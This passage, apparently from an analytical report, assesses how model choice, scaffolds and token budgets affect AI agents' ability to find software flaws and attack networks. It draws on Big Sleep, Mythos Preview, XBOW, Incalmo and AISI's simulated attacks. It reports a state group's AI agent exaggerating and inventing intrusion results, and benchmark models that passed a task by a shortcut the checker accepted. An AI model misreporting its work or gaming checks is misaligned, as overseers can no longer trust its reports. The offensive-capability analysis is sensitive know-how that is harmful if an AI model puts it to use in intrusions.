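Galea Curmi and Wilde later found the opposite pattern, with a better scaffold helping the weakest model most. The two results may be compatible, because Galea Curmi and Wilde's improved scaffold supplied information (a fuller prompt and a map of the program), while Naptime supplied tools that the model had to use in the right order. Information seems to help weak models most, as the extra sentence helped Flash, whereas tools mainly help models that are good enough to use them.

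Google had little to gain commercially from the Naptime results, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as Google's best model. But the tests were easy, because each program was short and certain to contain a flaw, and the model always attacked it through the same kind of input. Glazunov and Brand point out that much of real security research is finding the right place to look, which these tests leave out.

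### Big Sleep in real software

Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind joined the project. The agent's first real-world find was a memory error in SQLite, a database engine built into many programs. Google Project Zero reported it to SQLite's developers in early October 2024, and they fixed it the same day, before the error reached an official release. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the four models in the Naptime tests.

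Google's Big Sleep team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed trivial ones by hand and gave the agent one change at a time, asking it to look for related problems that the change had not fixed. Security researchers call this variant analysis. It suits language models because it replaces an open-ended search with a specific theory that a mistake made once has probably been made again nearby.

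The flaw was in a function that handles column numbers. The function did not account for SQLite's use of −1 as a special value for a row's built-in identifier, so it could write to memory just before the start of a small table. The agent began with a vague theory about a different function. It adapted the test that came with the code change, but that test needed a component missing from the team's build. The agent then searched the source code for a built-in substitute, wrote a new query and crashed the program in a place it had not targeted. It explained the flaw accurately only after seeing the crash.

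The model, the tools and the researchers all contributed to this find. The debugger helped the model turn a vague and partly wrong theory into a precise one. By the team's account, the model's knowledge of SQLite exceeded their own, and it could skip steps that the researchers would have had to look up. The researchers chose SQLite because Team Atlanta had found a less serious flaw there during DARPA's contest, and they picked the starting points. They did not publish how many code changes the agent went through before it succeeded.

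The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing. After 150 processor-hours the fuzzer had not triggered it, even though its starting inputs contained the right keywords. Earlier fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because OSS-Fuzz tests a build of SQLite without the affected extension. The team said a fuzzer written for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

In July 2025 Google announced a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which attackers were preparing to use. Joyce (2025), who heads the Google threat intelligence group that supplied the lead, writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Google believes this was the first time an AI agent directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild. A Google spokesperson told The Record, in *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, that the group's analysts had found signs that attackers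 were staging a zero-day but could not identify the flaw. The analysts passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it.

Google declined to describe the clues. Joyce says a person doing the same job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, which suggests the team already knew which program to examine and possibly which versions. If so, the agent's task was far narrower than searching SQLite for any flaw. The case is good evidence that Big Sleep helps analysts who already have a lead, but weak evidence about what it can find on its own.

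In August 2025, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security, announced the first 20 vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep, mostly in open-source programs such as FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. The agent finds and reproduces each flaw on its own, and a person then verifies it, according to Çelebi (2025) in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*. Google lists later disclosures on a public issue tracker.

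Google's figures for 2026 cover its Chrome browser as a whole. *Stronger with every update* (Google, 2026) reports that the Chrome security team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. This total counts repairs and doesn't show how many of the bugs Big Sleep found. Language models now draft fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, and outsiders had sent the team more bug reports by March than in all of 2025. The team also reports that its daily scans of new code, which run Big Sleep together with Google's patching agent, CodeMender, stopped over 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May 2026.

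### What Google has disclosed about the model

Google said Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the first SQLite flaw. For the 20 flaws it found in 2025, Adkins said only that Gemini powers Big Sleep, and Joyce names no model for CVE-2025-6965. Big Sleep is therefore better understood as a scaffold than as a model, although The Record called it a large language model. Glazunov and Brand designed its predecessor, Naptime, to work with any model, so Google could change the Gemini version without renaming Big Sleep.

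The later Chrome work is even harder to attribute. In early 2026 the Chrome team built a new scaffold around Gemini, which found a 13-year-old flaw that could have let a compromised web page's process read files on the user's computer. The team then added support for open-weight models and other proprietary ones. It also gave the models a record of every known Chrome vulnerability and the project's full code history, added a second agent to criticise the first one's findings, and scanned the same code repeatedly because results vary between runs. The team reports no test of what any of these changes contributed. SecurityWeek notes that Google was one of roughly 50 organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview, so Gemini may not have found all of the Chrome bugs.

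### Mythos Preview in a simple scaffold

Anthropic's scaffold is little more than a container and a one-paragraph prompt, so it leaves more to the model than Google's does. Mythos Preview works inside Claude Code and decides when to run the program, add logging or start a debugger. Carlini and colleagues had used the same scaffold in earlier bug hunts, so a difference between those results and Mythos Preview's is less likely to come from the scaffold than it would be at Google.

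Each run was cheap, but the search needed many of them. The thousand runs over OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, or about $20 each, and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means between 36 and 60, each finding cost roughly $330 to $560 in model usage. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost about $10,000. These figures exclude the cost of the contractors who checked reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. They also do not show how many of the thousand runs found the most serious OpenBSD flaw, so we cannot estimate how many more runs a weaker model would have needed.

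The claim of thousands of serious flaws rests partly on extrapolation. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues project from this sample that they have found over a thousand critical flaws. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws at the time, so Anthropic withheld most details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports instead. A fingerprint lets Anthropic prove later that it had a given document in April, but not that the document describes a real flaw, as the researchers point out.

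Carlini and colleagues report two direct comparisons with earlier Claude models. In one, each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). In the other, the models tried to build exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine.

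| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor crashes (grades 1 and 2) | about 250–275 | about 250–275 | 595 |
| More serious crashes (grades 3 and 4) | 1 | 1 | a handful |
| Full control (grade 5) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Working Firefox exploits | not reported | 2 | 181 |

Minor crashes are the closest thing here to a measure of discovery, and Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many. An older model might narrow that gap with more attempts, since each model had only one run per entry point. The researchers also say that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, including the Linux kernel. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has since found over 270 flaws with Mythos Preview's help, according to SecurityWeek, compared with the 112 that Anthropic reported using Opus 4.6. The totals come from different teams that did different amounts of searching,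 so their ratio is weak evidence of how the models compare.

Exploit building improved far more. The Firefox test isolates this skill well because the models were given the flaws in advance. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. If it made 300 attempts, it needed about 150 per exploit, so running it more times would have been an expensive substitute for a better model. Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, a step short of a working exploit, in another 29 cases. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines a compromised page, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary Firefox user's computer.

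The models also differed in how much help they needed. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of the FreeBSD operating system and built an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of the machine. Nobody intervened after the first request. An independent security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. For some browser exploits, however, the researchers worked with the model to make the attack more serious.

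In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered defences. It succeeded nearly a dozen times at an easier task, chaining two to four flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. The FreeBSD exploit was possible partly because the usual defences happened not to cover the vulnerable code.

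Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos 100 known Linux flaws. The model judged 40 potentially exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of those. Remembering training data may have helped, since in a few cases the model referred to published instructions for exploiting the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for unpublished flaws.

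### Newer is not the same as larger

Comparing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview shows the combined effect of everything that changed between the two releases. A developer may use more compute to train a new release, but it usually also changes the training text, the amount of practice the model gets at coding and using tools, and how long the model reasons before acting. The general improvements that Carlini and colleagues credit could come from more compute or from better use of the same compute, and Anthropic has not released the figures needed to separate the two.

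Using the same scaffold and number of runs does not equalize inference compute. A model that works longer before giving up uses more tokens per run, and Carlini and colleagues do not report this figure for each model. Longer searches could therefore explain part of the advantage in the crash test, but they are less likely to explain the Firefox result, where the gap is about ninetyfold.

Models from the same developer and generation offer a better test of size, because they are more likely to share data and methods. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 caused about the same number of crashes, although Opus is more expensive and presumably larger. That is mild evidence against size mattering much for discovery at that level. The comparison doesn't show whether size matters for exploits, because both models scored almost zero at the higher grades. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro provide similar evidence. The gap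 between them was large on one kind of test but shrank after a better prompt, and the small gap on the other kind closed after more attempts. We don't know how much larger the bigger model is in either pair.

A newer light model can also beat an older heavy one, so size alone doesn't decide the outcome. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) ran three models a fixed number of times on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google sells as a fast and cheap model, found 47 distinct confirmed issues, while Opus 4.6 found 36. A version of Flash with extra security training found 55.

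The test favoured Google in some ways. V8 is Google's own code, Google's researchers chose the task, and Anthropic had released newer models than Opus 4.6. Popa and Flynn left more recent rivals out of a related Chrome test because their safety guardrails made them refuse the work. That is a reasonable explanation, but the test still lacks the strongest competitors.

Google's next releases show how quickly a model can improve without an apparent increase in size. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Gemini 3.8 Flash arrived three weeks after 3.7 Flash, at the same speed and price, and was substantially better at software engineering. Google attributes the improvement to several innovations, including demanding cybersecurity training. Speed and price tend to follow the number of active parameters, so the two models are probably similar in size. Google may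 still have used more training compute, since extra training doesn't add parameters. The new model also uses more tokens on hard tasks, so some of its advantage comes from extra inference.

To separate the effect of scale from that of model generation, a developer would have to train models of different sizes on the same data with the same methods, then run them in the same scaffold with equal token budgets. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published such a test on vulnerability discovery. Both companies sell the models they evaluate, and each chose which comparisons to release. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, so few outsiders could repeat its comparisons with Opus 4.6, although the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated networks. The reported flaws are easier to verify than these comparisons, because the fixes for SQLite, FFmpeg and FreeBSD are public.

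## What do autonomous penetration-testing agents run on?

The best-known agents run on general-purpose models from the leading AI companies, and they usually improve a great deal when their developers switch to a newer model. Much weaker models can carry out short attacks with a good scaffold, and a system called Incalmo lets them carry out even attacks across several machines. Models differ most in long attacks, where each step depends on earlier ones.

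### Attacking a running system

A penetration tester attacks a computer system with its owner's permission, to find ways in before an intruder does. Big Sleep and Mythos Preview mostly worked from source code, but a penetration tester often has none and must learn how a website or network behaves by sending requests and studying the replies. Some flaws don't appear in the source code at all, and Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, points out that many arise from configuration or from a combination of parts that are each safe alone. Ziegler works at XBOW, which sells a penetration-testing agent. In XBOW's tests of Mythos Preview, taking away the live website hurt results more than taking away the source code, even though every flaw in the test set was visible in the code.

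A penetration test also takes many steps in the right order. To reach a database inside a company's network, an agent might have to work out which machines exist, break into one, find a password there and try it on another. An agent that misreads an early reply can spend the rest of the attempt on a machine that offers no route to the database. Mistakes matter less in code scanning, because an error about one file does not affect the search of the next.

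Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the agent gets one chance at each. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish the attack 19% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% would finish 72% of the time. Real agents can retry a step, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but a small gain in reliability can still greatly increase the number of completed attacks.

### XBOW on HackerOne

In June 2025, XBOW's agent ranked first in the US on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report security flaws. No automated system had done so before, according to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*. The company had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Recipients had fixed 130 of the flaws and acknowledged another 303. They had classed 208 reports as duplicates and 245 as informative or not applicable, and 158 were awaiting a decision.

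If duplicates count as real flaws, about 72% of the decided reports were valid. That is a good rate for an automated tool, but it is inconsistent with XBOW's claim that program owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

Critics in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* thought XBOW's agent had collected many low-impact flaws and would struggle with complex ones. The first point is only partly right, because over the 90 days before XBOW published its figures, the companies receiving its reports rated 296 of 885 flaws as high or critical. But these ratings measure potential damage, and a damaging flaw can be easy to find.

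XBOW owed its ranking to much more than its model. The agent could test thousands of web applications at once, and the company built software that scored possible targets so that the agent spent its time on promising ones. Staff helped work out which targets each company allowed, and reviewed every report before submission. XBOW also built validators, which check each finding automatically. For example, to confirm that an attack can run code in a visitor's browser, a validator opens the page in a real browser and checks whether the code runs. Some validators use a language model. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, credits the ones that do not. XBOW (2025) later announced that the agent had reached first place worldwide that August.

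### Changing the model inside XBOW

XBOW's internal tests are better evidence about models than the ranking is, because they change the model and keep the agent the same. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) describes the part of the agent that these tests measure. It receives one section of a website and one type of flaw, and has 80 actions (commands, scripts or uses of attack tools) to demonstrate the flaw. After that, starting a new agent is more efficient, because it doesn't start with the old one's false assumptions.

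The company has changed models often. GPT-4 was the best model it could find until Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook Anthropic's models in spring 2025, and Sonnet 4 then overtook Gemini.

That spring XBOW also began to mix models, a method Ziegler calls an alloy. At each step the agent picks one of two models at random and gives it the whole conversation, with the other model's messages presented as its own. With two attempts per case, Sonnet 4 alone solved 57.5% of the cases, while a mixture of Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 68.8%. Ziegler attributes the improvement to the fact that solving a case takes several good ideas, and different models tend to produce different ones.

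This gain came from the scaffold, with no new model or extra model calls, but the gain required two strong models from different companies. Mixing models from the same company only gave the average of the two, and a much weaker partner could make the mixture worse.

GPT-5 then beat the mixture. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the agent's solve rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and that it broke into nearly twice as many live HackerOne targets in the same time. In single runs, the agent with GPT-5 found 70% of the flaws that the mixture had found, while the mixture found only 23% of GPT-5's. Among flaws that let an outsider read files on the server, 18% of the mixture's findings were false alarms, compared with none of GPT-5's.

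OpenAI's own tests had shown no such gain. GPT-5 scored about the same as its predecessor, o3, on security puzzles, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without help. De Moor and Ziegler credit XBOW's platform for the difference. The platform explains why OpenAI's tests missed the improvement, but XBOW used it both before and after switching models, so the rise from 55% to 79% came from the model. XBOW had also tried o3, with little success. Together, the results suggest that a poor scaffold can hide how much better a new model is.

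De Moor and Ziegler do not know exactly why GPT-5 did so well. They noticed that it wrote long, correct sequences of commands, which they think reflects training that emphasized this skill more. If so, the content of the training mattered, perhaps more than its size.

Two further releases brought gains of similar size. Ziegler tested Mythos Preview, and *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) reports on the model that XBOW added to its product in June 2026. The table shows how much each change of engine reduced the share of flaws the agent missed. The first two reductions are calculated from the solve rates above.

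| New engine | Old engine | Reduction in missed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet 4 | 27% (two attempts each) |
| GPT-5 | Mixture of Sonnet and Gemini | 53% |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 42%, or 55% with source code |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5 | 75% |

If Ford's two figures come from the same set of cases, Opus 4.6 missed fewer than half as many flaws as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-5.5 without source code also did better than GPT-5 with source code. The reductions cannot be multiplied, because once the agent had mastered the older cases, XBOW replaced them with harder ones.

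XBOW sells the agent, keeps its benchmark private and chooses which results to publish. Its conclusion that strong models still need a good platform also helps sell its product. The benchmark consists of open-source applications with already known flaws, so a newer model's training data may include descriptions of some of them. Still, XBOW can switch model suppliers at any time, and every model it has named as its best so far came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

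Smaller models can do some of the supporting work in an attack. XBOW asks a model to judge whether each script is safe to run against a customer's site. On a set of borderline cases, Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's light model, was right 90.1% of the time, Opus 4.6 81.2% and Mythos Preview 77.8%. XBOW had tuned its prompts for Haiku, which makes the comparison unfair to the larger models, but the result shows that a cheap model with a suitable prompt can make a narrow judgement that comes up hundreds of times in a test.

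### ARTEMIS and human testers

Researchers at Stanford built a scaffold called ARTEMIS and compared it with security professionals on an organisation's live network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that ARTEMIS performed well against them and cost much less.

The conditions may have favoured the agent. The human testers had at most ten hours of active work, spread over four days, whereas most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The organisation's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The groups were too small for meaningful statistical tests.

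The ARTEMIS study left comparisons of different models inside the agent to later work. Its result shows that a complete system can compete with professionals over a short period, but we can't tell from it how much worse the agent would have performed with a weaker model.

### Weaker models with simpler choices

Incalmo offers better evidence on weaker models because its developers varied the model and the scaffold separately. When a model attacks a network by typing commands, one wrong command can derail the attack. Incalmo instead lets the model plan in larger steps, such as searching a certain machine for passwords, and specialised agents work out and run the commands for each step.

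*Incalmo* (2025) reports that its system obtained critical assets in 37 of 40 simulated networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use. In the ablations, larger units of action mattered more than model size, and the system succeeded in most networks even with Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

This is the strongest evidence here that a scaffold can replace a better model. But the ready-made actions contain the designers' knowledge of how such attacks usually go, so part of the skill has moved from the model into the software. Although the researchers designed Incalmo for unfamiliar networks, an attack that needs an action they did not provide would depend on what the model can do alone. Haiku 3.5 is also small only by the standards of a leading AI company.

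*Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) tested six small open-weight models with almost no scaffold. McGrath, who works at the security firm TrustedSec, ran the models on a local server and had them attack Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop used for training. Each model had one tool for sending web requests and another for encoding text. It faced eight tasks, such as getting past a login page or opening another customer's basket, and had 100 attempts at each, with 5 to 10 turns per attempt.

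| Model | Parameters | Pass rate | Average tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 98.5% | 3,895 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 97.5% | 5,034 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 24 billion | 95.6% | 2,651 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | about 87 billion in total | 92.0% | 11,356 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 86.5% | 11,646 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 85.4% | 16,924 |

Size did not predict success. The largest model came fourth of six, and Qwen3, which other researchers have fine-tuned for penetration testing, came last. However, the tasks were easy. The models needed about two or three turns on average, and some prompts included step-by-step instructions. All six models knew Juice Shop from their training. In one task, the models were supposed to crack a secret key, but they almost always passed by logging in and reusing the access they already had, which the automatic check accepted.

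McGrath had also dropped three models, with 3, 14 and 20 billion parameters, because they could not use the tools reliably. The largest, GPT-OSS-20b, has only 3.6 billion active parameters. A model therefore seems to need a minimum level of competence to start even a simple attack, though better tool descriptions might lower that minimum.

Qwen3.5, a much stronger model that ranked second in the table, failed all 256 attempts at longer tasks that required extracting information from a database piece by piece, and McGrath removed those tasks from the final set. He suspects the scaffold caused the failures, since it gave the model no way to record what it had learned. Claude Code, running a frontier model, solved all of the benchmark's challenges in under ten minutes, but it has both a better model and a far better scaffold, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

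### AISI's 32-step network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published the cleanest comparison of models on a long attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

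In the first results, from April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The three completed attempts account for 96 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came largely from the three attempts it completed.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

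Results from a second simulation make it more likely that the improvement is real. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and never completed the attack, while the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Later versions of a model usually have the same number of parameters, so this gain probably came from further training rather than a larger model.

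Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from the first results that a human expert would do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. The success rate matters a good deal to that calculation because an attacker also pays for failed attempts. At 3 successes in 10, a completed attack takes more than three attempts on average, and at 6 in 10 it takes fewer than two. If the newer version's higher rate is real and its attempts cost about the same, it halves the average cost of a completed attack.

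AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and few of the security tools that companies normally use, and the models face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The models it compared all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the tests don't show how far a small open-weight model would get.

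### What a larger token budget adds

Another AISI study gives a reason to expect the gap between models to widen as token budgets grow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and tracked how their scores changed as they used more tokens. The two cyber benchmarks were The Last Ones and a set of 71 shorter security puzzles, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt at each puzzle.

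These budgets are smaller than they sound because they count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its conversation at every step. In the study's main experiment, once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary. If an attempt at The Last Ones works the same way, 100 million tokens cover roughly 770 steps with the conversation at that length.

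McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, and that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A test with a small budget can therefore make an old and a new model look closer than they are. Of the six longest tasks in AISI's set of short security tasks, GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached 100 million tokens.

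AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit so that it can compare models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The tasks are now almost too short to measure further gains, because the longest would take an expert 12 hours and only six would take eight hours or more.

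Newer models may gain more from extra tokens because they recover better from mistakes. XBOW restarts its agents after 80 actions because they accumulate false assumptions. A model that can't detect its mistakes will use the extra tokens to build on them.

### What one group of intruders used

In the best-documented case, real-world attackers made a similar choice to XBOW's. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic found the group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

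The group combined a general commercial model with ordinary, mostly open-source security tools. It focused its development effort on software that divided the work into small tasks, tracked progress and passed results from one stage to the next. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

The AI often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. People had to check its reports, a step that XBOW's validators automate. Anthropic regards these false claims as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

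A well-funded state group could have run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no company could watch it or close its accounts. Its choice of Claude is mild evidence that the better model was worth the risk, though the group may simply have expected to escape notice. The case can't show how common this choice is, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models and would not know of attackers who ran open models privately. Anthropic also does not say which Claude model the group used.

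### How far scaffolds and tokens make up for a weaker model

Incalmo's results suggest that scaffolds can make up for most of the difference between models when their designers know in advance which kinds of action an attack needs. They make up for less when the agent has to work out its own approach. XBOW already had specialised tools, a coordinator and automatic checks, and new models still cut the number of flaws it missed by about half. A weak model in a good scaffold may beat a strong one in a bare loop, as McGrath suspects, but an attacker who can build a good scaffold can usually put a strong model in it too.

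An attacker can use extra tokens for a longer attempt or for more attempts. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30% at first, seven attempts would give it a better than 90% chance of at least one success. At 60%, three attempts would be enough. Opus 4.6 failed in all ten of its attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, so an attacker who made enough attempts might also succeed with the older model.

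Ziegler reports that Anthropic planned to charge five times as much for Mythos Preview as for an Opus model, and that at equal estimated cost, other models given more time did better on XBOW's benchmark. For many uses, he would rather let GPT-5.5 work for as long as it needs. But GPT-5.5 is also a frontier model, about as good as Mythos Preview on that benchmark, so the result is little evidence about whether a small model could replace either one.

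Repeated attempts are also riskier against a live target than in a test, because each failed attack on a defended network may alert the people who run it, whereas someone searching source code can fail repeatedly without being noticed. AISI's simulations don't penalise retries, so they probably overstate how well extra tokens can substitute for skill in a real intrusion. AISI is now building networks with active defences, and running a small open-weight model with Incalmo's actions on one of them would test that substitution much more directly.

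## Can small open models find the bugs that frontier models found?

When given the relevant code, small open-weight models can recognise one of the best-known flaws that Mythos Preview found. Most of them miss a subtler one, and they often report flaws in sound code. A scaffold can narrow the search and remove many false alarms. AISLE, the company that argues hardest for cheap models, has found hundreds of real flaws with its own system, but it doesn't say how much of that work small models did.

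### One function at a time

AISLE published its test on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, extracted the function containing each of several flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models, six of them open-weight. Each model got a single request and no tools, so it could only read the code and answer.

The FreeBSD flaw is a buffer overflow, the same kind of mistake as in the invented login server. Fort told the models in the prompt that the data came from the network and that the message set how much the code copied. All eight models found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters.

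The OpenBSD flaw is a logic error in the code that tracks which parts of a data transfer have arrived. Finding it requires working out what happens when the code compares two numbers so far apart that the arithmetic wraps around. The models were prompted to consider this wraparound, but only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning. Qwen3 32B declared the code secure.

The table gives Fort's grades for the OpenBSD flaw, together with the results of a later test on the repaired FreeBSD function.

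| Model | Active parameters | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | False alarms on the repaired FreeBSD function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.1 billion | A+ | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | not listed | A− | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | B+ | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | B− | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not listed | C+ | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6 billion | C | 3 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | not listed | D | 2 of 3 |
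| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | F | 1 of 3 |

The number of active parameters doesn't predict the grades, which supports Fort's view that ability is "jagged", meaning uneven from task to task. But each grade is based on one answer, and another attempt might have changed the ranking. Fort accepts that these results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a search without hints.

Fort also tested models on a short Java program that looks open to SQL injection, a common attack on databases, but discards the user's input. GPT-OSS-20b recognized this, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every GPT-4.1 model did not. Fort describes the pattern as close to inverse scaling, in which performance falls as models grow. Within a single developer's range, however, larger models mostly did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in all three runs and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash in none, while OpenAI's o3 was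 right three times and o4-mini once. The test is also a single small exercise that was almost certainly in the models' training data.

### The same function after the repair

After publication, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort called this a fair test and ran six of the models three times on each version. They caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code and gave false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. The false alarms were usually based on the claim that a negative length could slip past the new check, which is wrong because the code stores the length as an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative.

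A bug report from these models is weak evidence. They flagged the flawed version of the function every time and the sound version two-thirds of the time, so a report raises the odds that the function is flawed by a factor of only 1.5.

Suppose a codebase has 100,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and the models behave on all of them as they did here. They would find all 10 flaws and raise about 66,700 false alarms, or roughly 6,700 per flaw. At ten minutes per report, one reviewer would need about 11,000 hours, more than five working years.

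The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower than two-thirds, because the repaired function still looks almost exactly like a vulnerable one and the prompt encouraged the models to look for trouble. But even a rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms for the 10 flaws.

GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on the repaired code, but three runs are too few to establish that it is reliable. If its true false-positive rate on this function is p, the chance of three clean runs is (1 − p)³. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 63%:

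(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

At the usual 95% confidence level, three clean runs show only that the false-positive rate is below about 63%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 clean results in a row, each from a different sound function, because repeated runs on one function don't measure the rate on others.

Fort's reply is that a scaffold has to catch such errors before a maintainer sees them.

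### When the model gets the whole file

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the code-scanning vendor Semgrep, tested how much isolating the function had helped. Semgrep asked three leading proprietary models and two it counts as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, simply to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts with the whole file and eight with the function alone. The table shows how often each model's main finding was in the right function.

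| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function alone | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | unclear | 0 | unclear |

Semgrep's text and tables are inconsistent about how DeepSeek R1 did on the FreeBSD function. On the OpenBSD function, the model described the mistake but concluded at least once that the code was safe.

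When given the whole file, the models led with the right function in 3 of 80 attempts and mentioned it after some other bug in another 18. When they were given only the function, naming the right place was trivial, so Semgrep also checked whether each answer contained the three parts of the OpenBSD explanation. Judging by Semgrep's labels, the models nearly always missed one part, the wraparound, which appeared in 4 of 40 answers. Fort had specifically told his models to consider it.

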